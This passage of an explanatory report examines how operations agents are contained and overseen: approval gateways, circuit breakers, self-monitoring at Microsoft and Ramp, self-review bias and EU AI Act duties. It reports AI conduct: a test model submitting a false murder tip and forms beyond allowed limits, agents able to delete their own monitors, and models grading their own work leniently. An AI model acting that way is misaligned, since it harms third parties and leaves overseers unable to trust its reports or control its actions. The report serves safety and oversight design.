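After several months, the agents were resolving more than 90% of incidents whose causes were well understood without human help. The incidents they handled took minutes to resolve, down from hours. They made an unnecessary repair in fewer than 5% of cases. According to Malik, none of those repairs visibly affected customers, and no action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

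These results are encouraging, but Malik gives limits and percentages without the number of incidents they are based on. A rate just under 5% would mean almost 500 unnecessary changes a month if the system handled 10,000 cases, but at most four if it handled 100. An absence of customer harm would be strong evidence after 100,000 repairs but weak evidence after 100. The 90% figure applies only to familiar faults with tested instructions. The 5% figure counts only repairs made when nothing needed fixing, not wrong repairs for real faults.

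Malik explains more clearly how an agent can lose authority than Google, which has published little on the subject. An agent is promoted only after sustained results on five measures, including how often engineers override it and how often its changes are rolled back. If failures on one type of incident pass a threshold, a circuit breaker demotes the agent for that type. If failures rise across all types, a second breaker can return the whole system to giving advice only. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds or report how often either breaker has tripped.

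### A Kubernetes design with tiers, exact approvals and circuit breakers

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) assumes that an attacker may completely control the agent, which is a harsher assumption than STRATUS makes. Its design therefore puts every limit outside the model. It sorts the agent's tools into tiers and gives each tier different rules in development (where engineers write and try out code), staging and production.

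| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change or do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the change |
| Change the system | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to a person | Approval required |
| Delete | Approval required | Approval required | Forbidden |

The tiers let engineers watch an agent make many changes where mistakes do little harm. In production, the agent can still propose code changes, as GitHub's agents do.

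As at Google, a separate gateway checks each request. Kubernetes then applies its own rules, so some protection remains if the gateway is misconfigured or someone bypasses it with a stolen credential. The rules need careful wording, however. The paper's sample rule stops an agent from reducing a service to zero copies but allows one, which would be almost as bad for a busy shop that normally runs 50. Production changes need approval under this design, so an engineer might catch the mistake, but in staging the change would go through with only a notice.

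#### Approval for one exact request

When a request needs approval, the gateway pauses it and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact settings and the result of a dry run. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes, and ties the approval to that code. If an engineer approves a restart of the checkout service and the agent then tries to restart the payment service, the code won't match and the gateway will refuse the request.

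The approval also expires, so the agent can't save it for another night. Podala Narasimha doesn't specify whether an approval works only once. If it can be reused, an agent could restart the checkout service several times before the approval expired, with each request matching the same code. Marking an approval as used after the first attempt would prevent this.

#### When the circuit breaker opens

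The design limits how many changes an agent may make in a given period, as well as its spending and its use of tools. A circuit breaker adds a test of whether the changes are working. It stops the agent and hands the incident to a person in any of three situations:

- Repairs to the same object keep failing.
- The rules keep refusing the agent's requests, which may mean that an attacker is directing it.
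- A change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it.

Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service whose real problem is a faulty database. Each restart is a permitted action, so a list of forbidden commands would never stop the agent, but the breaker stops it after a limited number of attempts. Podala Narasimha considers runaway repairs of this kind the most likely harm in practice, because they can happen without an attacker.

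Nobody has reported a test of the complete design. Podala Narasimha works through four scenarios on paper and proposes experiments, but does not measure how many attacks the controls would stop or how much they would slow ordinary repairs.

### Signed certificates and a fresh check

An approval can be out of date even when it covers the exact request. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, June 2026) proposes that every change require a signed certificate and that software check the live system again just before acting. The agent has no production credentials. It submits a request, which the system turns into a contract stating the target, the required conditions, the expected result and how to reverse the change. The system attaches a hash of the evidence so that nobody can later substitute different readings.

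A risk score determines which checks the contract must pass:

risk = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the blast radius, P is any increase in access rights, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is the difficulty of reversing the change, and U is the uncertainty of the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. Because the score is a sum, low scores on four terms may offset a high score on the fifth, so a permanent deletion on one small server might look only moderately risky. Policy rules can override the score, and some actions, such as deleting audit logs, are always forbidden.

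Restarting a program that stores no data may need only an automatic policy check. A firewall change needs votes from several independent checking programs and signatures from people. If the request passes, the system signs a short-lived certificate. A separate service called the broker then verifies the signature, the contract, the time limit and the current policy. It also checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the production system still resembles the evidence. The broker obtains a credential and makes the change only after these checks pass. If it can't tell whether a high-risk certificate has been revoked, it does not make the change.

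The last check compares the live system with the original evidence, so it protects only the conditions recorded in that evidence. At the online shop, suppose a report opens some temporary files at 03:35 and an engineer approves their deletion at 03:40. If the evidence included a finding that no program was using the files, the broker would detect the change and refuse the deletion. But the shop's original request listed that question as unchecked, so the broker would have no earlier answer to compare and would miss the report.

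He and Yu built a prototype and ran 500 requests through it five times on a single workstation. It chose the same checks as human experts for 96.8% of requests and reduced the number needing human approval by 68.2%. The unsafe admission rate was 0.4%, or about ten of the 2,500 attempts. Because the runs repeated the same requests, all ten could have come from as few as two distinct requests. The broker's own check typically took less than a millisecond, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

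The prototype changed only simulated systems and used recorded or artificial data as evidence. The test therefore shows that the software can issue and check certificates quickly, but not that it would prevent outages. A certificate also can't correct a false measurement, such as a reading from a stuck disk sensor.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower system, which responds to attacks on school and university networks and has made real firewall changes in a laboratory. Fixed rules choose the response, and the language model only explains the alert. A person approves medium-risk cases. The software checks a list of protected addresses when an alert arrives and again immediately before blocking an address, in case an administrator has added it in the meantime. Blocks are temporary,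 so a mistaken one ends even if nobody notices it. In a test with 100 queued alerts, the system created no duplicate tasks and no unintended firewall rules. This is good evidence that the fixed rules worked as written, but the model had no authority that could have caused harm.

### One night with a capped agent

A hypothetical company runs its website on 20 equal groups of servers. An agent runs every hour and may take one group out of service per run without approval if it judges the group faulty. Nobody is watching from 23:00 to 07:00, so the agent runs eight times unattended.

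On this night, the fault is in a database that all the groups share, so every group is producing errors and the agent identifies a different one as the cause each hour. The cap allows all eight removals, so by morning the website has lost 8 ÷ 20 = 40% of its capacity. If each group was using 60% of its capacity at the start and traffic stays the same, the remaining 12 are now full (60% × 20 ÷ 12 = 100%). If left alone for 20 hours over a weekend, the agent could remove every group.

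With a circuit breaker that opens after two failed fixes, the agent removes one group at 23:00 and another at midnight. The errors continue, so the breaker blocks further removals and pages an engineer. The website has lost 2 of its 20 groups, or 10% of its capacity, and the other 18 are about 67% full.

The breaker's count has to be stored outside the agent, because each scheduled run starts afresh and would otherwise reset it to zero every hour. The count also has to cover all the groups together. The agent chooses a new group each time, so a breaker that waited for two failures on the same group would never open here. Podala Narasimha's rule about changes that don't improve the signal would catch the problem, possibly after the first removal.

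The system can also misjudge whether a fix has worked. If traffic falls overnight, errors may fall with it, and the system could record a useless removal as a success. A fixed limit of two groups out of service at once doesn't depend on that judgement. Undo would help further by returning each group to service after a failed fix, which would keep the loss to 5% at a time.

The next table lists the agent's authority with the breaker and the two-group limit in place, but without automatic undo.

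| What the agent can bring about | Conditions | What enforces them | Worst result in one night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read metrics and logs | None | Read-only credential | No production change |
| Take a group out of service | One per run, two out at once, stop after two failed fixes | Execution gateway | 10% of capacity lost |
| Return a group it removed | Group passes a health check | Execution gateway | Users reach two faulty groups if the check misses the fault |
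| Cause automatic scaling to add servers | A removal raises the load on other groups | Spending limit in the scaling service | Cost of two extra groups |
| Restart or resize servers | A person approves the exact request, which then expires | Execution gateway | Whatever the person approved |
| Delete servers, or change alerts, limits or its own schedule | Never | No permission, and no tool on the gateway's list | None |

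The fourth row is easy to overlook because the agent has no permission to add servers itself. The third column matters just as much, because if the company put the breaker and the two-group limit only in the agent's instructions, the cap of one group per run would be the only limit enforced, and the worst result in the second row would return to 40%.

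## Agents that monitor and repair their own deployments

Some companies use an operations agent to look after its own software, including the alarms that warn people when it is working badly. Microsoft gives Azure SRE Agent a dedicated copy of itself for this purpose, according to Shamir_AbdulAziz's *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (2026). The agent may then have to investigate a fault in its own code, propose a change to the alarm that revealed the fault, and report whether the problem is over. Auditors address such conflicts with separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes or makes a change must not approve or audit it. A separate copy doesn't satisfy this rule by itself, because both copies run the same software and can make the same mistakes.

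### One alarm and two fixes

In February 2026, Microsoft's engineers received an alert that Azure SRE Agent was using a cache less. When many requests to a language model begin with the same text, the model's provider can store its work on that text and reuse it, which makes later requests cheaper and faster. The engineers asked the agent itself to find the cause, as sanchitmehta recounts in *The Agent that investigates itself* (2026).

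The agent started two helpers in parallel, one to check whether the alarm's rule was sound and the other to check whether caching had got worse. They worked separately so that neither explanation would influence the other, and the main agent then merged their conclusions.

The agent found that its requests to Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, never used the cache. This was normal, because they averaged about 180 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and Anthropic caches only Haiku requests of at least 4,096 tokens. The agent did find a problem with its requests to the larger Claude Opus, where the share of text that came from the cache had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week. It traced the fall to a single code change, which had rearranged its prompts so that they no longer began with the same text.

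It submitted one fix to the code, restoring the common opening of the prompts, and one to the alarm, excluding requests that can't use the cache.

The alarm fix may well be correct. Suppose short requests make up 20% of the text and count as 0%, while Opus requests make up the other 80%. With Opus at 70%, the combined figure is 56%. If short requests grew to 40% of the text, the combined figure would drop to 42% with nothing broken, and somebody would investigate a false alarm. Leaving out the short requests prevents this. It also makes the real fault easier to see. When Opus drops from 70% to 48%, its own figure falls by 22 points, but the combined figure falls by only about 18.

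The alarm fix still needs independent review, because the new rule could hide real faults if it wrongly classes requests as unable to use the cache. A rule that excludes short requests would keep the broken Opus requests in the figure. A looser rule might exclude any request whose opening never repeats, but the faulty code change had produced such requests, so the alarm would have stopped while the fault continued. Even the length rule could hide a later bug that cut long prompts into short pieces.

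A reviewer could check that the new rule still fires on data from the week of the drop and doesn't fire on data in which only the number of short requests grows. Somebody other than the agent should choose these tests, because an agent that has misunderstood caching could write a bad rule and a test that the rule passes. The Microsoft account doesn't mention who reviewed the alarm fix.

### The agent's daily search for its own errors

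Microsoft started using the agent on itself because engineers couldn't keep up with reviewing its work. Each week they read 50 of the about 10,000 investigation threads it handled, or 0.5%. They also chose threads with low scores, so they might never have seen a wrong diagnosis with a good score.

Choosing threads at random would help, but 50 is too few. If 1% of the week's 10,000 threads contained a serious mistake, a random 50 would include at least one of those 100 threads only about 40% of the time. Engineers would have to read about 300 threads to raise that chance to 95%.

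Microsoft set up a daily task in which an agent searches the past 24 hours for failures in its own calls to language models, such as timeouts, refused requests and replies that break off halfway. The agent groups similar errors, traces the most common groups to their causes in the code, and proposes fixes. Engineers review each fix before merging it. Over two weeks, these errors fell by more than 80%.

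That is a large improvement, and the human review makes it more credible. But the figure counts logged errors, so it would also fall if a change stopped an error from being logged without fixing it. It also leaves out investigations that ran smoothly but reached the wrong conclusion. Another Microsoft figure covers those better. On-call engineers judged whether investigations of unfamiliar incidents had addressed the real cause. They judged that 45% had before Microsoft gave the agent its source code, instructions and past notes as ordinary files to search, and 75% afterwards. These engineers had handled the incidents themselves, so the agent couldn't improve the score by changing a log.

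The agent also helped fill out parts of its own Responsible AI review, Microsoft's assessment of a product's risks, "with strict human review". An agent can reasonably supply facts, such as which systems it connects to. Letting it list its own risks is harder to justify, because a reviewer who starts from a completed list tends to check what is there and may not notice what is missing. In one of the four failures Microsoft later described, this agent treated keeping a GitHub credential as an ordinary step, and an agent that does so would probably leave that risk off the form. The reviewers could avoid this by writing their own list before reading the agent's.

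### Ramp's nightly tests and thousand monitors

*How we made Ramp Sheets self-maintaining* describes a similar system for a spreadsheet tool made by Ramp, a financial technology company. At first, a scheduled agent tested the tool every night in a separate copy of the software. The agent tried the main features, stress-tested recent code changes and looked for hidden bugs. It found several real bugs a day and proposed fixes. In one case, it discovered that the software could report a spreadsheet as finished a few seconds before the saved file contained the latest values.

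But the agent read the same files and ran the same tests every night, so it missed bugs that appear only in unusual situations. It also struggled to tell which of Ramp's many measurements mattered. Ramp therefore had agents write monitors, which are rules that fire when errors, delays or other measurements look abnormal. Whenever engineers merge a code change, an agent reads it and writes monitors for the new code. When a monitor fires, another agent reproduces the fault, prepares a fix and notifies the team. Within a few weeks Ramp went from ten monitors to over a thousand, one for every 75 lines of code. The system caught 40 real bugs in its first week.

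It also produced many false alarms because the agents had chosen poor thresholds. Ramp added a step in which an agent first judges whether an alert is real, and adjusts or deletes the monitor if it considers the alert noise. Engineers review every code change before merging it, but Ramp describes no such review for changes to monitors. An agent may therefore be able to remove, without human approval, a monitor that would have detected a real fault.

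### Separating four duties

Microsoft's and Ramp's systems raise four conflicts of interest. An agent may choose what counts as a fault, edit the alarm that detects it, judge its own repair, and write the record that others rely on. A company can separate these duties and still leave some of them with the agent.

#### Choosing what counts as a fault

Ramp's agents write monitors by reading the code, so the monitors mostly detect departures from what the code was meant to do. If the online shop's code charged customers the wrong tax without producing an error, such a monitor might never fire. Microsoft's daily task starts with the most common errors, so a rare error that sends one customer's data to another would never reach the top of its list.

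The people responsible for the service should therefore define the failures that matter most to its users, and the agent shouldn't be able to change those definitions. The shop might count any failed test purchase as a fault, whatever the agent concludes about its cause. Ramp itself advises companies to keep their handwritten monitors, because the generated ones are "not yet reliable enough to be your only line of defense".

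Users can also provide evidence that the agent doesn't control. Google's Detectr system collects complaints from social media, customer support and forums, groups similar ones, and sends a report to the team concerned. It also uses a language model, but its evidence comes from people outside the monitored system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Detectr was the main way Google escalated many outages and that it has shortened their effect on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

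#### Editing the alarm

Loosening or deleting an alarm is much more dangerous than tightening one, although too many strict alarms will overwhelm the team with alerts. An agent could reasonably be allowed to add alarms on its own but need approval to loosen or delete them.

So that the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation, the company can leave the old rule running silently beside the new one for two weeks. An engineer checks what happened whenever only the old rule fires. With a thousand monitors, this could take more time than the team has. Ramp could reasonably let agents delete monitors that other agents wrote, provided they can't change or delete the hand-written ones.

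#### Judging its own repair

Ramp's agent proposes a fix only after it has reproduced the fault in a test and the fix has passed that test. This is much better evidence than the agent's opinion, because the test runs the real code. But the agent may write a test that is too narrow. Ramp Sheets once failed on a spreadsheet with an unusual kind of image. A fix that silently discarded the user's image would pass a test that checked only whether the failure recurred.

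Google isolates the agents that write code from those that test or review it. The tests come from the specification, so they are less likely to repeat the coding agent's assumptions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't require the two groups of agents to use different models, so both could still misread the specification in the same way.

Google is less strict when it evaluates AI Operator. After a failed repair, the language model that graded the agent can file a bug with a plan for improving the agent. If engineers adopt the plan, the same model may later grade an agent that follows the model's advice. Google's fixed comparison of the agent's final action with human-verified repairs limits this problem, but it doesn't cover the agent's reasoning.

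Since 9 October 2026, customers have been able to ask AWS for a Review of an investigation its operations agent has completed. According to AWS, a Review contains a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful" and a breakdown by criterion. In November, AWS added automatic Reviews of a sample of investigations. During the preview, customers can set the sampling rate to a whole number from 1 to 10, though AWS's change log gives no unit. If the number is a percentage, a customer with 200 investigations a month would get 2 to 20 automatic Reviews.

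Checking a sample can reveal that the agent often misdiagnoses one type of fault, but it will usually miss any particular bad repair. Google's separation applies before the code is released, so it may stop a bad repair. The AWS verdict also leaves room for doubt, since an investigation may help an engineer without finding the right cause. A team using both methods would have a separate agent test each repair, then have a person check a random sample of those that passed.

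#### Writing the record

Agents' records affect later decisions as well as audits. When a Ramp agent proposes a fix, it links to the fix in the monitor's description, and other agents leave the alert alone while that fix is open. This prevents duplicate fixes, but if a wrong fix waits three days for review, the agents will ignore the alert for all three. The link should expire sooner if the fault is serious.

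Azure SRE Agent keeps notes from past investigations in files that it reads and edits. If it records a guess as a confirmed cause, a later run may treat the guess as evidence, much as the agent relied on an old case when it shut down the virtual machine. According to sanchitmehta, Microsoft uses timestamps and marks old entries as outdated, but has no systematic way to handle notes that conflict or are no longer true.

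The software that carries out a change should record the time, the command, the target and the result. The agent can add its explanation in a separate field, but it shouldn't be able to edit or delete the record or the explanation later. A person or an independent test should confirm a cause before the agent's notes list it as confirmed.

In April 2026, Shamir_AbdulAziz repeated Microsoft's March figure of about 35,000 incidents but reported over 50,000 hours saved, where Microsoft had reported 20,000. This raises the average saving from about 34 minutes per incident to about 86. The April figure may cover more kinds of work, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how each figure was calculated.

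### Leniency toward a model's own work

Separation matters more when models judge their own work less strictly than they judge other work. Experiments suggest that they often do, though the size of the effect varies widely.

Khullar and colleagues found that models rate work more leniently when it comes from the same conversation. In their test with code fixes, a model rating in a new conversation would score a working fix above a failed one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Scores rose most for failed fixes, which most need a strict reviewer. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

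Models acting as judges can also give higher scores to other models in their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this tendency in GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. The effects were small, but about as large as the 0.02-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so they could change which of two similar models ranked higher.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) later found the same tendency in all four model families it tested. The study collected 9,312 judgements in which a model chose the better of two responses, and no model judged its own. Responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict.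 A larger problem was that the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses.

These studies compared written answers, so their percentages may not apply to repairs. The studies still give a company good reason not to rely solely on approval from the agent itself or a sister model.

#### Whether a different model solves the problem

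Using a different model as the reviewer removes one source of leniency, but that model can be a worse reviewer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer that couldn't run the code returned either the same program or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed all the hidden tests.

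| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably, so self-review can help. But when it reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that had worked and fixed only three. In this test, the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether the reviewer came from another company. A reviewer that could only accept or reject repairs couldn't have broken those programs, though it could have rejected good repairs.

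Different models find somewhat different mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude.

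The best reviewer can also depend on the type of mistake. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested how well a second model, the auditor, corrected judgements influenced by misleading cues. When the cue appealed to authority, an auditor from the same model family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue, but no single auditor was best for all four.

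Using a different model as the reviewer therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, especially since strong models from different companies often make the same errors. A company should choose its reviewer by testing candidates on real mistakes its own agent has made. It should also prefer evidence that isn't written by a model, such as whether a test purchase succeeds after the repair.

### Faults that nobody else would look for

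Supporters of self-maintenance can reply that strict separation protects against a conflict of interest but leaves many faults undiscovered. Ramp says its system caught bugs that the team would never have prioritised. In one case, the agent had a fix ready moments after a user uploaded the spreadsheet with the unusual image. Microsoft's engineers couldn't read 10,000 threads a week. Their agent found the faulty cache change by comparing the logs with its own code, which an outside reviewer might not have had.

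This is a good argument for letting an agent search its own system as thoroughly as possible, but a much weaker one for letting it approve what it finds. A hidden bug may take hours to discover, but once the agent has written a test that reproduces it, an engineer can run the test in minutes. If each of Ramp's 40 bugs took 11 minutes to review, the whole week's review would take a little over seven hours. The agent also doesn't need to delete alarms to do its search, since it can mark an alarm as noisy and let someone else decide whether to delete it.

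The reply is weaker when the agent finds nothing. An engineer can rerun a failing test, but a report that all is well leaves nothing to rerun. To find out how often that report is wrong, someone other than the agent has to measure which faults it misses and how long they last.

### Who should measure detection time

An incident at Anthropic shows how long an organisation can fail to notice its own mistake. At 23:27 on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall a person matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages in an automated test. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating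 accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the testing process and added a further check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*.

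The model wasn't monitoring a live service, so this isn't an example of an operations agent overlooking its own fault. But Anthropic, which ran the test and had the transcripts, still took over ten weeks to find the mistake. Until then, the tip could not have appeared in any internal average of detection times, because an undetected mistake has no detection time. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes, and its operator finds eight after an hour each and reports an average of one hour. If an outsider finds the other two after 70 days, the average for all ten is about 14 days.

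Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases and calls their real-world impact "minimal". In one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An agent with that belief might report that it had stopped in time, while the website's records would show a submission, so the time of a mistake should come from outside records.

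However, waiting for outsiders to complain isn't enough. The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. Complaints work better when a fault affects many people who can see it. In August 2025, three technical faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's internal checks didn't catch the faults at first, and many user reports led to their discovery, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

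A more reliable method is to have a separate team plant harmless faults and time the response. For example, the team could stop the clean-up job on a spare copy of the shop's database server without telling the agent or the engineers who run it. The team would measure the time from stopping the job until an engineer received a correct report, without relying on the times the agent recorded. If the agent found 18 of 20 such faults within an hour, the team would report the two it missed along with the average time for the other 18. The agent shouldn't have access to the schedule of planted faults or the team's results, because a later run could use either to recognise the test.

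## Who is responsible: law, official guidance and contracts

No court can fine an AI agent or order it to pay compensation, so responsibility for a harmful change falls on a person or a company. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but its strictest rules don't apply to most operations agents. Official guidance written for agents covers many more, but it is mostly voluntary. For an ordinary business, who is responsible therefore depends mainly on general law, its contracts and its records.

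### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a power company buys an agent to monitor its grid, the seller is the provider and the power company is the deployer. Three articles matter most for operations agents:

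- **Article 12 (logs).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it works in use.
- **Article 14 (human oversight).** The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They need to be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it safely.
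- **Article 26 (the deployer's duties).** The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. An agent that makes repairs alone at night might therefore comply if somebody can interrupt it. No court has decided whether oversight is "effective" when everyone who could stop the agent is asleep.

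### Which operations agents count as high-risk

Operations agents are most likely to be high-risk when they work on critical infrastructure. The law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026) sets out three conditions that must all be met. The agent must be a safety component. It must help to run a power, heating, gas or water supply, traffic on the roads, or digital infrastructure that counts as critical. Finally, a member state must have designated the company that uses it a "critical entity" under a separate law. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

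| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It protects people and the building |
| Manages trouble tickets or predicts network load | No | It improves the service |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
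| Looks for intruders in a grid's computer network | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

In these examples, whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, not its authority. The grid system is high-risk even if it can only advise, while an agent that could shut down every server in an online shop would not be. Cloud computing counts as critical digital infrastructure, but an agent that redirects traffic to keep websites available would probably not be high-risk either, because the Commission looks for systems that directly protect against physical harm. The loss of PocketOS's bookings was serious for its customers but was not physical harm.

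Requiring a person to approve an agent's proposals limits its authority but doesn't by itself exempt it from the Act's high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. But the European Commission says that a system which makes a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and doesn't qualify. A proposal to shut down part of a grid is a specific recommendation, so this exemption doesn't cover an agent that makes one.

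Some cases remain uncertain. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system whose only purpose is automation or better performance no longer counts as having a safety function, but a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. For example, an agent that restarts the software controlling a city's water pumps may be sold as automation, but a bad restart could cut off the water. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) came out two months before this amendment and state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

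Under Article 25, a customer that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to a power company that bought a general operations agent to maintain its website and then set it to monitor the grid.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The July regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to an update that month to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

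Systems already on the market before the relevant date don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

The exception for existing systems is hard to apply to agents because their makers update them so often. Suppose a grid operator installs a read-only agent in November 2027, and six months later the provider lets it switch power lines. That would probably be a significant change, since the agent could now cause a blackout. It would be harder to judge whether a change is significant if the provider replaced the agent's language model but kept the agent read-only.

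The European Union already requires all providers and deployers of AI, including ordinary businesses, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though not to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A company with an operations agent that trains its engineers to meet this duty could show them what an approval request leaves out.

### Official guidance written for agents

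The most detailed guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises never granting agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access". It recommends human approval for actions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, and says that people, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. It also tells organisations to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors", though this could mean assigning them to a team instead of a named person.

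The agencies also recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice would rule out many of the repairs that Google, AWS and Microsoft offer or perform, including changes to production databases. But the agencies also explain in the same document how to control high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some organisations to go further. The guidance isn't binding and carries a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. A court or an insurer might still treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

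Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, is broader. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts, which include "assessing and bounding the risks upfront" and "making humans meaningfully accountable". The government updated it in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers companies that use somebody else's agent, so they remain accountable too.

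The Australian Government has written an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI. Government agencies "must" continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. Suggested methods include checking that an agent "acts only within its permitted scope", for example that it doesn't delete audit logs if it isn't allowed to, and allocating monitoring responsibilities so that they don't overlap. Agencies "should" also set up a central "control tower" that shows which agents are running. The wording is firmer than Singapore's, but the addendum applies to government agencies, not private companies.

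NIST is working on identity for AI agents, and private companies generally follow its publications voluntarily. The joint security guidance already refers companies to NIST's zero trust design, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside its network. The security agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and checking its identity and permissions again for each request. Common standards for agent identity are still lacking, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts them among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

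### When a supplier's agent takes part

Responsibility is simplest when one organisation runs every agent in the system, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance. If the online shop's agent makes a harmful change, the shop can read the agent's logs, withdraw its credentials and tighten its rules the same night.

A company has less of that control when a supplier's agent is involved. Under what the report calls federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, but none can control the others' agents. Suppose the shop's agent asks a storage company's agent for more disk space. The storage agent makes room by moving old files to slower disks, and pages that need those files stop loading. Both agents may have followed their own companies' rules. The shop can prevent its agent from asking again, but it can't inspect the storage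 agent's reasoning or stop it from moving more files.

The two companies may also have different incentives, and Reid and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures. For example, a supplier that charges by volume has little reason to make its agent good at finding files to delete.

The shop therefore needs its contract to restore some of the control it has lost. The contract should give the shop access to the supplier's logs and the phone number of someone who can stop the supplier's agent at night, and it should limit what the agents may ask each other to do. In the report's third category, open environments, agents deal with unknown agents on the public internet, and there may be no contract. A company has little reason to let such agents influence its production systems.

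### What vendors' terms cover

Microsoft attaches an acknowledgement to Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode. When a user editing a scheduled task selects that mode, an information icon appears, and clicking it opens text on the agent's boundaries, the limitations of AI models, the customer's responsibilities and liability terms. The documentation lists these subjects but doesn't reproduce the terms, so readers can't tell from it which losses Microsoft accepts or excludes. Customers should read the text and save a copy before they rely on the agent.

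The user may never see the terms, because the documentation describes an icon to click and no page that the user must read first. New tasks also default to Autonomous, so a user who keeps the default may never make the selection that brings up the icon. Whether the terms would still bind the employer depends on their wording, the employer's main contract with Microsoft and national law.

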